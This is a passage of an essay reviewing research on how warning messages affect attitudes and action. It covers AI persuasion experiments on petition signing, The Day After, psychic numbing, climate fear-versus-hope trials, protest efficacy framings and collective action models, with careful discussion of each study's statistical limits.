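| **Costly act** | She gives money or a free Saturday | Whether it affects the bill |

Opinions are easy to measure, so researchers measure them most often. This is a problem because the messages that change the most opinions don't always produce the most action.

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026), Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues tested whether AI models could persuade people to sign real petitions. They ran two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, who each had a text conversation with a model for about seven minutes on average. In most conversations, the researchers had instructed the model to persuade the participant to sign a petition on a subject such as nuclear war, child poverty or pig welfare. The control group talked with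 a model about a neutral subject such as recycling. Afterwards, participants could sign the petition by entering their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only completed signatures.

The conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. They also improved attitudes to the petitions, but the versions that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of AI model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst of the eight for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

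Despite the 14,779 participants, the evidence that attitudes and signing are unrelated is weaker than it may seem, because each correlation compares only a small number of conditions. With 15 conditions, the true correlation could plausibly lie anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, and with eight the range is wider. All eight strategies also raised signing by similar amounts, between 16.2 and 23.7 points, so there was little variation for attitudes to predict. By contrast, *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (2021) compares results from 317 studies of 22 message variations and concludes that messages' relative effectiveness is very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour.

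An exploratory analysis by Hackenburg and colleagues suggests one reason why a message's effect on attitudes could differ from its effect on action. Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already supported it. Many people already favour AI regulation without doing anything about it, so a test that measures only opinions could miss a message that gets them to act.

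Signing a petition is still a small thing to ask. Hackenburg and colleagues also measured donations, and the effect in the first experiment was 8p. They caution that it may be hard to get people into such conversations without paying them.

### Asking people which message they prefer

Campaigners with a dozen slogans and a small budget often want to rank them, and maximum difference scaling is a popular way to do it. Each participant sees three or four slogans at a time and picks the most and least compelling, repeating this with other combinations until every slogan has appeared several times. This forces people to choose, whereas on a rating scale they can give every slogan five out of five. A simple score for a slogan is the number of times people picked it as best minus the number of times they picked it as worst, all divided by the number of times they saw it. Commercial software fits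 a statistical model to the same choices.

Schramm and Lichters (2024), in *Incentive alignment in anchored MaxDiff yields superior predictive validity*, describe two limitations. The scores are only relative, so one slogan will rank first even if all twelve are useless. Researchers can fix that by also asking whether people would buy, or do, any of the things on offer. The choices are also hypothetical, which is harder to fix. They had 448 people choose between PlayStation games. When participants knew that they might receive a game they had picked, their answers predicted 64–66% of their choices in separate tasks with real prizes. Answers to purely hypothetical questions predicted 46–50% and overestimated demand.

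People can also find a warning compelling without being moved by it. In O'Keefe's 2018 review of 151 comparisons of paired messages, the message that people judged more persuasive was the more effective one in 58% of cases, which was not significantly better than chance.

Ganga Shreedhar, Joshua Hinton and Laura Thomas-Walters found a similar mismatch when they worked with the protest group Extinction Rebellion on Facebook adverts for local climate talks. People in focus groups said they preferred a polite request. LSE's *New insights on how climate movements can use social media* (2026) describes the randomised field test that followed, which reached over 350,000 Facebook users in and around Birmingham, Cardiff and Oxford. Each person saw either a polite invitation or an urgent instruction, with a picture of flooding, a protest or a diverse group of people. The instruction worked better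 than the invitation, and it worked best with the picture of flooding. In the interview *Tell, don't ask* (2026), Shreedhar said the phrase "don't stand by idly" was the most effective.

If the six adverts reached similar numbers of people, a test this large could reliably detect a gap of about 0.2 percentage points between two of them. It needed that sensitivity because few people clicked on any of the adverts. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Shreedhar et al. (2026)*, notes that even the best combination got a click rate of only 2% in the most responsive city and around 1.5% in the other two. The best combination also varied between cities.

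Nobody knows how many of those who clicked went to a talk. Glessmer adds that some may have clicked out of curiosity, or to confirm a prejudice about the group. Facebook's anonymity makes this difficult to check. *The choice of message and messenger to drive behavior change*, which tested adverts for wildfire advice there, could not follow up the people who saw them either. Shreedhar's summary for LSE that "asking nicely backfires" also goes further than the test allows. Polite adverts got fewer clicks than urgent ones, but the comparison can't show that they left anyone less willing to act than no advert would have. The test does show that a campaign that trusted its focus groups would have chosen the weaker advert.

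### Surveys before and after

When researchers can't randomly assign who receives a message, such as a film, a public talk or a month of protests, they may survey people before and after it. Social Change Lab commissioned the polling company YouGov to survey about 2,000 people in the UK before, during and after a disruptive campaign by the climate group Just Stop Oil.

Without a control group, a change between surveys could come from something other than the warning, such as a heatwave or a jump in energy prices. Chance alone can also make a result near 50% differ by about three points between two separate samples of 2,000 people, even when nobody has changed their mind.

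Surveys at events have other problems. People who attend a talk on AI risk chose to come, those who disliked it may leave before the second questionnaire, and those who stay can guess what answers the organisers hope for. Surveying similar non-attendees on the same two dates would help. If concern rose by eight points in the audience and five among the non-attendees, the talk probably accounts for about three points.

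An experiment can sometimes test part of the same question. *Disruptive environmental activism (2023–2025) had mixed but mainly positive effects* describes a trial that used 100 articles drawn at random from two years of mainstream news about disruptive protests. It compared 2,573 people who had just read one of the articles with 649 who had not. Reading an article made the environment more salient. Random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than a change between two polls, but reading one article on a screen is a poor substitute for weeks of news coverage and arguments with friends.

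### Did the message leave people better informed?

Researchers rarely check whether a warning made people's beliefs more accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants how much they had learned from the AI, and the answers closely tracked how much their attitudes changed. But people can feel they have learned a lot from a false claim.

A warning that raises a reader's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5% to 90% counts as a success on a measure of perceived risk, whether or not 90% is reasonable. For a familiar disease, researchers could compare the reader's estimate with the actual death rate. There is no such figure for human extinction, and experts disagree widely about how likely it is.

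Researchers could still check whether many of the beliefs a warning produces are accurate. After the nurse reads the message about the licensing bill, they could ask her what the bill would require of AI companies. They could also ask how much she thinks 50,000 calls would improve the bill's chances, and compare her answer with what happened to earlier bills. If she now thinks that nearly all AI researchers expect a catastrophe, surveys of those researchers can show whether she is right. If a message doubled the number of calls by convincing readers that victory was certain, these checks would show that it was misleading as well as effective.

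## Did fear or hope do more in campaigns on nuclear war and climate change?

In the early 1980s the Australian paediatrician Helen Caldicott toured the United States with a speech about what would happen if a small nuclear warhead exploded where her audience was sitting. Activists called it the "bombing run", and thousands of them traced their involvement to it. But by 1984 Jane Wales, the director of Physicians for Social Responsibility, which Caldicott had revived, thought the speech's time had passed. She said a listener had interrupted one evening to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?"

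### Psychic numbing

In *Scared stiff* (1986), an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Peter Sandman, a specialist in risk communication, and JoAnn Valenti asked why so few people worked to prevent a nuclear war that could kill them all. They ruled out apathy, because polls showed that Americans knew the threat was dire. They also doubted that people were too terrified to act, since most adults reported little fear.

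Their answer came from the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had studied survivors of Hiroshima and then the ways Americans avoid thinking about nuclear weapons. Lifton used the term "psychic numbing" for what happens when people stop themselves from feeling a terror they can't bear to face. Sandman and Valenti argued that the struggle not to feel uses up the energy a person would need to act. A little numbing can help, and Caldicott herself said that most of the time she baked cakes, sewed for her children and pretended that life would go on. But Sandman and Valenti thought most people numbed themselves too much.

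If they were right, a more frightening speech would only make numb people more numb. Graphic pictures of house fires might persuade someone to buy a smoke alarm, they wrote, but are beside the point for a person whose house is burning. (Thunberg used the same image 33 years later to argue for panic.) They recommended appealing to anger, love and hope, and giving people something to do. They said the first step should be easy and public and should feel effective. For example, someone who signs a petition out of politeness may then read the leaflet to find out why signing was a good idea.

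Sandman and Valenti knew that two recent reviews had reached the opposite conclusion, that stronger fear appeals persuade more. They replied that those experiments had tried to alarm calm people about their teeth or seat belts, and that hardly anyone had tested fear on people who were already very afraid, let alone numb. The objection is fair, but their own claim was also untested, and they called it a wager. Their idea of hope was also very broad. It included optimism, a sense of control, confidence in the solution, moral responsibility and a vision of a better world, so evidence for one of these may not support the others.

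In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) offered a less dramatic explanation. She reviewed more than 50 studies and found that the average American thought nuclear war fairly unlikely within ten years, expected to die if it came, and seldom thought about it. People in a Pittsburgh survey put the chance of nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three. A friend of Fiske's had the same odds of dying from cancer, believed she couldn't change them, and got on with her life. Some people called her brave and others said she was in denial.

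Fiske argued that inaction isn't irrational if people are right that their activism would change nothing. She also warned that researchers who worry about nuclear war may too readily assume that everyone else secretly worries too. Fuld and Nevin (1988), in *Why Doesnt Everyone Work to Prevent Nuclear-War*, likewise traced inaction to a sense that one person's actions make no difference.

Psychic numbing is hard to test, because a person who seems calm about nuclear war could be numb or could just not think about it much. But the two explanations predict different reactions to something that makes nuclear war very hard to ignore. Numb people should turn away from it, while the others should think about nuclear war more for a while and do a little more of whatever they were already inclined to do.

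### The Day After

On 20 November 1983, ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television drama about people dying in the Midwest after a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it, according to *'Remember! it's Only a Movie!'* (Overpeck, 2012). Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties because they expected the film to win people over to their cause, and supporters of nuclear deterrence feared that it would.

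Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, surveyed a sample of households two weeks before the film's broadcast and again afterwards. People thought about nuclear war more after the film. They also felt less able to do anything to prevent one, rated their chances of survival lower and had less desire to survive. Schofield and Pavelchak called these reactions depressive. Yet the same people were more likely than before to say they intended to take part in anti-nuclear activities, and the increase was greatest among those who had watched the film.

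Witte's model would have predicted fear control rather than more plans to act. Perhaps the fall in efficacy was too small to matter, or perhaps it is easy to tell an interviewer that you plan to act. The film also can't explain all the changes, because many of them appeared in people who hadn't seen it but had been exposed to weeks of news coverage and argument.

*The Day After* did not change what people wanted the government to do. In *Before and After "The Day After"*, Adams and colleagues (1984) interviewed 510 people by telephone on the evening of the broadcast before it began and another 418 after it ended, and found no change in support for a mutual freeze. Samples this size could have missed a shift of up to about five percentage points, but Fiske found the same result in study after study, including some done months later. She explained that about 77% of Americans already supported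 a mutual freeze, which left little room for an increase, and that the film did not cover policy or whether political action works.

Adams and colleagues did find one change. The share of respondents who declined to say whether Ronald Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from 47% before the film to 58% afterwards. This helped Reagan, whose arms build-up the freeze campaigners opposed. *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), a later article on the survey, describes this as a rally-round-the-flag effect. It also examines messages to the White House, Congress and ABC, and concludes that the film had not mobilised a new anti-nuclear crusade.

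Fiske reports that some viewers called a toll-free anti-nuclear number given out on television and contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, mostly to ask for information. The extra attention to nuclear war faded after several weeks.

On the whole, people's responses to the film fit Fiske's explanation better than Lifton's. After seeing it, they were far less likely to say they put the threat of nuclear war out of their minds, and a few looked for more information about it. If they had been numb, they should have done the reverse. The gloomier mood that Schofield and Pavelchak measured is some evidence for Lifton, but it didn't reduce people's stated willingness to act.

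The film's reputation as a turning point in public opinion, which Trippenbach and colleagues repeat when they argue for more concrete AI warnings, is therefore hard to support. The film made a remote danger vivid to an enormous audience but did not change that audience's views on policy.

### Did a sense of control lead people to protest?

In 1983, the psychologists Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw compared anti-nuclear activists with the general public. According to Sandman and Valenti's summary, the activists thought nuclear war was more likely than other people did and worried about it more, but they were also more likely to think that citizens could prevent it.

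Tyler and McGraw also studied survivalists, who build shelters and store food. According to Fiske, the survivalists thought nuclear war fairly probable too, but believed that nobody could prevent it and that they could live through it. Each group responded to the danger in the way it thought would work. Several other studies in Fiske's review also found that activists believed unusually strongly in political action.

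None of these comparisons shows that the belief came before the action. People may become more confident by going to meetings and meeting others who care, and Sandman and Valenti argued that action builds hope. Fox-Cardamone, Hinkle and Hogue (2000) also found contrary evidence in *The Correlates of Antinuclear Activism*. They asked people about their attitudes to nuclear weapons, the support they expected from others and how effective they thought they could be, then gave them several opportunities to take anti-nuclear action. Attitudes predicted who acted, but perceived efficacy did not.

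An experiment avoids the problem of which came first. McClenney and Neiss (1989) gave people a frightening message about nuclear arms, a message meant to increase their sense of efficacy, or plain information. Men were less likely to act after the frightening message than after either of the others, whereas women were more likely to. McClenney and Neiss attributed the men's result to a "macho" response, in which men have learned not to show fear. If the difference is real, an average over both sexes could make fear seem to have no effect when it affected men and women in opposite ways. But differences between subgroups in a single experiment often disappear when somebody repeats it, and the explanation sounds as if it was devised after the result.

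*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a University of Connecticut dissertation, found no effect of having seen the film *The Day After*, but people who felt more control over political events were more likely to have watched it. Researchers who simply surveyed viewers and non-viewers could easily mistake that difference for an effect of the film.

### What the freeze movement can show

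The nuclear freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop adding to their nuclear arsenals. In June 1982 hundreds of thousands of people marched in New York against nuclear weapons, and by then polls found that as many as eight in ten Americans favoured a freeze, though about as many suspected the Soviet Union would cheat. Sandman and Valenti say the campaign attracted millions of new activists that year because it offered "credible hope". Frightened people could now work for a simple step that both governments could take.

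That may be correct, but 1982 was also a frightening year. Reagan was building up the armed forces, and one of his defence officials had said that people could survive a nuclear war in covered ditches if there were enough shovels. According to Overpeck, three quarters of Americans polled in late 1981 expected a nuclear war within a few years. Catholic bishops, Protestant churches and film stars had endorsed the freeze. The campaign had public fear, a concrete remedy and respected supporters at about the same time, so their effects are hard to separate.

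The movement's decline doesn't show whether fear or hope did more, either. Sandman and Valenti wrote that by 1985 many of the new activists could no longer base their hope on the freeze, and some had gone back to doing nothing. But by then Reagan had won re-election and the two governments had resumed arms talks, so people could have left because they felt defeated, safer, or tired. The sociologist David Meyer observes of nuclear protest that the attention an issue gets isn't necessarily related to its urgency.

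The freeze counts against the claim that fear of annihilation always paralyses people, because a mass movement grew up among so many who expected a nuclear war. But it can't show that hope moved them.

Support for the freeze also peaked well before *The Day After*, so the film can't have created it. Mohr (1985), in *Peace Movement Needs To Empower People, Not Just Educate them*, thought such films had made North Americans more supportive of disarmament. Mohr cited a poll in which 87% of Canadians favoured a freeze, but a poll taken after a film can't show that the film changed opinion. Mohr also observed that large numbers of viewers had not become active in the peace movement, which agrees with what researchers found at the time.

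### Eleven attempts in 63 countries

Climate researchers have run the kind of randomised test that anti-nuclear campaigners lacked. In the largest, *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) asked experts to propose ways of motivating people, then tested 11 of the proposals on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They measured belief in climate change, support for climate policy, willingness to share climate information, and how much work participants did on an effortful task to have trees planted.

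A different intervention came out on top for each of the first three outcomes.

- Making climate change feel closer strengthened beliefs the most, by 2.3%.
- Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised policy support the most, by 2.6%.
- Inducing negative emotions raised willingness to share information the most, by 12.1%.

None of the 11 interventions increased tree planting, and several reduced it. A small sample can't explain the failure, since an even split would put about 5,000 people in each group. Some interventions may have used up participants' patience. A person who has just written a letter to the future, or read several upsetting paragraphs, might be less willing to start a tedious task.

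Many more people wanted to share the gloomy message than any other, but a campaigner who chose it on that basis would have no reason to expect more trees to be planted. A post that reaches a thousand people may still do more good than planting a tree, but only if some of those people then do something that takes effort.

Hope did no better. One of the 11 interventions described successful collective action, which was roughly the closest any of them came to an agency message. It did not produce the largest gain on any outcome, and it did not increase tree planting either.

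### How a message ends

Three experiments published in 2020 tested hope and gloom more directly by giving Americans the same climate message with different endings. In the first, 200 people read a text with either an optimistic or a pessimistic ending. In the second, 449 people watched a video in which only the last six seconds differed, and then read the closing paragraphs from the first experiment. The pessimistic ending still left open the possibility of turning things around.

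People who got the pessimistic ending saw climate change as a bigger risk than those who got the optimistic one. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the first experiment (5.66 against 5.20 on a scale from 0 to 7) and passed it in the second (5.56 against 5.17). Neither experiment included people who saw a neutral ending or none, so the pessimistic ending may have raised people's sense of risk, or the optimistic one may have lowered it. These explanations have quite different implications for campaigners.

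The third experiment is the most relevant to agency. The researchers recruited a nationally representative panel of 1,115 people and added a fatalistic ending suggesting it was already too late. They then asked participants how far they agreed that their own actions influence climate change.

The researchers' comparison of the three groups doesn't show that pessimistic endings increase that belief. The averages were so close that no two groups can have differed by more than about 0.05 points on a four-point scale. The researchers concluded that pessimistic endings do increase it from a mediation analysis, in which they attributed an increase of 0.09 points to the pessimistic ending's greater emotional intensity.

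That figure has the usual weakness of mediation analysis, since people who already care about the climate may both find the message more intense and believe more strongly in their own influence. Even if the 0.09 were real, something else about the pessimistic ending must have lowered that belief by a similar amount, since the total effect was about zero.

More surprisingly, the fatalistic ending, which told people that it was too late, did not make them any less likely to say that their actions influence the climate. Participants rated this ending only slightly more negative than the pessimistic one, so they may not have taken it to heart. A few lines on a screen are also unlikely to change a belief that someone has held for years.

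### Bright and dark futures

*Can you picture it?* (Troy, Norman and colleagues, 2024) included a control group, which the experiments on endings lacked. In October 2022, 382 American adults were randomly assigned to read one of four blog posts. The first described a dark 2040, with worse flooding and more disease, after people had failed to come together. The second described a bright 2040 after they had succeeded. The third described both futures, and the fourth, the control, was about hand-washing. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, their feelings and how likely they were to take various climate actions over the next year.

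| Post | Fear | Hope | Arguing back | Intention to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Dark future** | 3.88 | 2.52 | 3.09 | 4.20 |
| **Bright future** | 2.07 | 3.99 | 3.57 | 3.78 |
| **Both futures** | 3.21 | 3.09 | 3.54 | 3.68 |
| **Handwashing** | 1.63 | 3.55 | 2.86 | 3.65 |

The dark post frightened people and made them much less hopeful. Readers of the bright post were not significantly more hopeful than readers of the handwashing post. The bright post raised hope only among people who already had above-average confidence that society could tackle climate change by acting together. It also made readers argue with the text in their heads more than the handwashing post did, and it did not make a good future easier to imagine.

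None of the differences in intention was statistically significant, though the dark post had the highest average. Its lead of 0.55 points over the handwashing post would have been significant if Troy and colleagues had compared only those two groups, but not after correcting for comparisons among all four. With about 95 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.65 points or more, so its results are weak evidence that the posts had no effect.

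In this test, the post that combined the two futures made readers fearful and led them to argue back, but left them no more hopeful than the control group. Combining the futures had seemed a natural way to get the benefits of both fear and hope, and the post followed the order in Nabi's account of emotional flow, from fear to hope. Because readers' hope didn't rise, the test doesn't show what a successful shift would have done. The combined post was also about twice as long as the others, which may have tried some readers' patience.

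### Letters from 2050

A more personal version of the two futures did no better. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, March 2026) reported an experiment on 1,654 American parents with a child aged 15 or under. One group read a factual report about two possible versions of 2050, one in which the public supports strong climate policies and one in which it rejects them. Another group read about the same futures in letters from a stranger living in 2050. The last group read letters that an AI model wrote in the voice of their own child, grown up, using the child's name, age and home town.

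The letters made parents feel more for people living in 2050, by about 0.6 points on average. They didn't change support for a package of climate policies. On a seven-point scale, the effect was −0.01 for the stranger's letters and −0.05 for the child's. Parents could also donate a 50-cent bonus to a reforestation charity. The share who did so was three or four percentage points higher with the letters, a difference within the margin of error.

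The letters also made the good future seem less likely, by 0.42 points for the stranger's and 0.30 for the child's. Perhaps a vivid picture of a world that has solved the problem reminds people how far away that world is. Powdthavee and colleagues had not planned this analysis, so the result needs to be tested in a new study. It does resemble the response to Troy's bright future, which readers also resisted.

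Every parent in the trial, including those who read the report, saw both a good future and a bad one, so the trial tested whether a personal letter works better than a dry summary, not whether hope works better than fear. It also lost participants unevenly. The analysis kept only people who had read about both futures, which left 659 in the report group but 480 in the group with letters from their own child. The parents who finished the letters were probably more interested, which should have made the letters look more effective than they were, but they had no detectable effect on policy support.

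This may not conflict with the 63-country tournament, where a letter produced the biggest gain in policy support. Those participants wrote the letter themselves, which demands more thought than reading one. The gain was also only 2.6%. If that means 2.6% of the whole scale, it is about 0.16 points out of seven, which is within Powdthavee's margin of error for the stranger's letters (up to 0.18).

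### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict in this research comes from comparing different outcomes.

| Test | What changed | What did not improve |
|---|---|---|
| ***The Day After*** | Attention to nuclear war, intentions, calls for information | Support for a freeze, protests to the government |
| **Vlasceanu and colleagues** | Willingness to share information, and slightly beliefs and policy support | Tree planting |
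| **Climate messages with different endings** | Perceived risk | The belief that one's own actions matter |
| **Troy and colleagues** | Fear, hope, arguing back | Intention to act |
| **Powdthavee and colleagues** | Sympathy for people in 2050 | Policy support, donations |

Messages changed what people felt in nearly every test. They sometimes changed what people were willing to do when it took little effort, such as passing on information or ringing a free number. Clicking on an advert also takes little effort, and among the Extinction Rebellion adverts, a picture of flooding drew the most clicks. No message in the table clearly got people to do something that took a lot of effort.

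The difficulty of an act probably matters in its own right, because an alarmed person can share a post within seconds, while planting trees by completing a tedious task, or joining a local group, leaves time for the alarm to fade. After *The Day After*, it faded within a few weeks.

People's prior beliefs also affected the results. In the 63-country tournament, the interventions worked almost entirely on people who weren't climate sceptics. The experiments on endings seem to conflict with this, since the researchers suggested that gloomy endings are especially useful for conservatives. They based this on a stronger link between emotional intensity and perceived risk among conservatives. That link could exist even if the ending had changed nobody's mind, so the tournament is better evidence on this point.

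Finally, researchers use the words "hopeful" and "pessimistic" for very different texts. Troy's bright future included a ban on burning fossil fuels and new legal rights for animals. Readers who argued with it may have objected to those policies, and might have welcomed a bright future with cheap electricity and clean air. In both of Troy's main posts, the outcome depended on what people chose to do. The posts differed in whether people succeeded, so the comparison was between two agency messages, one with a happy ending.

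### Does doom paralyse people, or hope sedate them?

Most of these studies found no sign that people who received a frightening message were less willing to act than those who received none. *The Day After* left people feeling less able to prevent a war, yet more of them said they would try. Readers of Troy's dark post reported a full point less hope than readers of the control post, but their intentions to act were at least as strong. Even the message that it was too late for the climate did not change people's belief in their own influence.

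Two results point the other way. McClenney and Neiss found that frightened men did less, and several of the 11 climate interventions reduced tree planting. The difference between men and women needs to be replicated, and fatigue may explain the drop in tree planting. A more serious limitation is that nearly all of these studies gave people one film or one short text. Sandman and Valenti were worried about people who had lived with the threat for years and had heard the speech before. Someone who reads about extinction every day might well become numb to it, and a 12-minute experiment would not detect that.

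The claim that hope makes people complacent also has little support. Readers of Troy's bright future had slightly stronger intentions than the control group (3.78 against 3.65), and the margin of error makes a decrease of more than about a third of a point unlikely. The optimistic endings were associated with a lower sense of risk than the pessimistic ones, but without a neutral ending for comparison, we can't tell whether optimism lowered it or pessimism raised it. News that emissions are already falling could more easily lead people to relax than a bright picture of 2040.

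Fear did somewhat more than hope in these studies. It did more to spread information, and it produced the highest intentions in Troy's experiment, though that second result may be due to chance. Neither emotion reliably got people to do anything hard. But most of the messages also did not answer the question from Caldicott's audience. Troy's readers learned that "we" could save or ruin the planet by 2040, but the posts did not give them a particular thing to do that week or any evidence that it would help.

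## Does telling people that action works make them act?

In the UK, 83% of people agree that everyone should be able to protest about issues they care about, but 73% think protest rarely or never makes a difference. Ostarek and colleagues tested whether evidence that protest works would lead more people to defend the right to protest. Unlike most of the climate messages, theirs came with a specific action to take, either signing a petition or contacting an MP.

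Each of the five framings gave a different reason to care about protest rights.

| Framing | More willing to act than the control group? | More clicks than the control group? | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Protest works, with examples of wins** | Yes, the largest rise | Yes, by 2 points | Smallest of the five |
| **Companies use the courts to shut down protest** | Yes | No clear rise | Largest of the five |
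| **Powers aimed at one cause can be turned on any cause** | Yes | No clear rise | Positive |
| **Police and courts treat protesters unfairly** | No | No clear rise | Positive |
| **Protest is a basic right under threat** | No | No clear rise | Positive |

The texts that changed opinions least got the most people to act. The basic-rights message, which British campaigners use most, did not increase willingness to act.

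The two-point rise is less certain than the table suggests. The trial summary doesn't give the control group's click rate, and a rise that small can be distinguished from chance only if that rate was about 2% or lower. If the rate was 1% in the control group and 3% with the message, for example, the message tripled the click rate, but the true rise could be anywhere from 0.4 to 3.6 points.

The trial also doesn't show that the other four framings had no effect on clicks. The unfair-treatment message got more clicks than the basic-rights message, so it may have had a small effect that the trial couldn't distinguish from zero. The best evidence for the "protest works" message is that it beat the basic-rights message in a direct comparison.

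"Protest works" also made readers feel that the new laws could affect them, so it was not purely a message about agency. Ostarek and colleagues advise campaigners to describe local victories, such as a library that protesters saved, and then explain how the laws endanger such protests. This combines a threat with evidence that people can do something about it.

A campaign that tells people action works also needs that claim to be true. In *Do protests work?*, a review of the strongest research on protest outcomes, Michael Dickens put 90% credence on protests working in certain contexts, but was unsure how far the results generalise. A successful campaign to save a library is weak evidence that marches could stop a race to build superintelligence.

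### Climate messages that raised hope but not action

*Using Political Efficacy Messages to Increase Climate Activism* (Feldman and Hart, 2015) reports a June 2014 experiment in which 425 American adults read a news article about climate change. Three versions of the article described a real Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposal, open to public comment, to cut carbon pollution from power plants. These versions differed mainly in one paragraph, which said that commenting was easy, that the agency listened to comments, or that the rule would help to slow warming. The control version described only the harms of climate change.

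All three articles about the proposal left readers more hopeful, with averages between 3.8 and 4.2 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.2 in the control group. But these readers did not have clearly stronger intentions to protest, donate, volunteer, sign petitions or contact officials over the next year (p = 0.59). About a fifth of all participants asked for a link to the EPA's comment page, and readers of the articles were not clearly more likely to do so (p = 0.34).

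Feldman and Hart suggest that two effects cancelled out. Hopeful and frightened readers both planned to do more, but among political moderates the articles tended to raise hope and reduce fear. For moderates who read that commenting was easy, the estimated effect on planned activism was +0.37 points through hope and −0.20 through fear. The net effect of 0.17 would be far too small to detect, because even with all readers included the experiment could reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 points or more.

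This account is plausible, but only a mediation analysis supports it. The control article also didn't mention the EPA's proposal, so readers may have become more hopeful just from learning that the government was doing something, whatever the article said about comments.

In *Ripple effects*, Hornsey, Chapman and Oelrichs (2021) tried to convince people that their own behaviour has wider effects by giving them four reasons: others copy what they see, companies respond to customers, politicians respond to voters, and small changes can build into larger ones. In the first experiment, with 491 people, the results were promising for participants' sense of efficacy and green intentions, but donations to an environmental campaign didn't rise.

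Hornsey and colleagues then ran a second experiment, with 801 people, designed to reduce the pressure on participants to give answers that would make them look good. This time the explanation had no significant effect on any measure, so some of the earlier improvement may have reflected politeness. They add that previous attempts to raise people's sense of efficacy about the climate by explicit instruction had also generally failed.

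People who come to believe that an action matters may still not take it. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair et al., 2025) found that information about the environmental impact of actions reliably made those actions seem more effective, but did not consistently get people to take them. Exercises in imagining the future did more to motivate both individual and collective action.

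The psychologists Camilleri and Larrick had more success with a simpler message about efficacy. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Overcoming Pseudoinefficacy with the Collective Aggregation Effect*, people thought an action would achieve more when they read the total benefit of many people taking it. "If 10,000 households insulate their lofts, the town can close a power station" may be easier to believe than a claim that one household will inspire the rest. But each household's contribution is still small, and people who believe in the total may still not insulate their lofts.

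The Stanford Daily's *Collective climate action is driven by positive messaging, Stanford research finds* (2026) is more encouraging. It covers a test of 17 approaches on 31,324 US residents. But a positive message doesn't have to contain evidence that action works. One of the 17 exercises, for example, asked people to write about protecting the environment for patriotic reasons.

### Why people join a protest

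Believing that protest works is only one reason people protest. The psychologist Martijn van Zomeren and two colleagues proposed a model with three reasons: people feel that their group has suffered an injustice, they believe that the group can put it right by acting together (collective efficacy), and they identify with the group.

In this model, identity strengthens the other two motives. If a hospital cuts nurses' pay, a nurse who feels strongly attached to her union is more likely to see the cut as an insult to "us" and to trust that "we" can reverse it. A colleague on the same pay who has never thought of herself as a union member may look for another job instead.

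*Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action* (van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears, 2008) tested its model by combining results from 182 samples. The average correlation with collective action was 0.35 for injustice, 0.34 for efficacy and 0.38 for identity. A correlation of 0.34 means differences in perceived efficacy account for about 12% of the variation in how much people protest or say they would. Measures of anger or resentment about an injustice correlated more strongly with action (0.49) than other measures of injustice did (0.31).

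A later and much larger review, *Toward a comprehensive and potentially cross-cultural model* (Agostini and van Zomeren, 2021), covered 403 samples and 123,707 people, and added moral conviction as a fourth motive. Efficacy correlated at 0.40 with what people said they supported or would do, but at only 0.24 with what they did.

Like the comparisons of anti-nuclear activists with the public, most of these studies can't show that the belief caused the action. In the 2008 review, the few studies that did allow causal conclusions found about the same average effect of efficacy as the rest, which is some evidence that the belief helps cause action. But a campaign also has to produce that belief. As Anspach and Draguljić (2025) point out in *Efficacy and Action*, researchers have firmly established that efficacy and action are correlated but know surprisingly little about which messages make people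 feel effective.

The model also doesn't fit extinction well. Van Zomeren and colleagues restricted their review to protests against a group's disadvantage, whereas an AI catastrophe would kill everybody, including the people who built the AI. Campaigners can supply a group and a grievance by saying that a few companies are gambling with the public's lives. The most similar message in the protest trial, about companies using the courts, changed attitudes mainly by making people angry. It also made them more willing to act, but it didn't clearly get more of them to click.

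Confidence in the group can also be a reason to leave the work to others. *Believing in making a difference to collective efforts* (2013) therefore introduced a narrower idea, participative efficacy, which is the belief that one's own actions will make a difference to the group's efforts. The nurse in Ohio has it if she thinks her call helps the campaign reach 50,000, even though it won't decide the vote alone. Three studies supported the idea, but all three were correlational.

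### When other people's efforts are a reason to stay at home

Suppose the council will keep a library open if at least three of five neighbours come to a meeting. One of them, Asha, values the library at £100 and her evening at £20. Her attendance changes the result only if exactly two of the other four come. If each of the four comes independently with probability q, the chance of that is 6q²(1 − q)².

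| Chance that each neighbour comes | Chance of success without Asha | Chance that Asha decides it | What her attendance is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3% | 15% | £15 |
| 50% | 31% | 38% | £38 |
| 80% | 82% | 15% | £15 |

If Asha cares only about the library and her evening, she goes to the meeting in the middle case and stays at home in the other two. News that raises her estimate from 20% to 50% therefore gets her to go. If her estimate rises from 50% to 80%, she does what economists call free-riding and stays at home, although she is now more confident that the campaign will succeed.

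Something similar may have happened in Hong Kong in 2016. In *Protests as Strategic Games*, Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019) asked university students a week before the annual pro-democracy march on 1 July whether they planned to go and how many other participants in the study they thought would. The day before the march, they told a random two thirds of the students that 17% planned to attend. Two weeks after the march, they asked 1,234 students whether they had gone.

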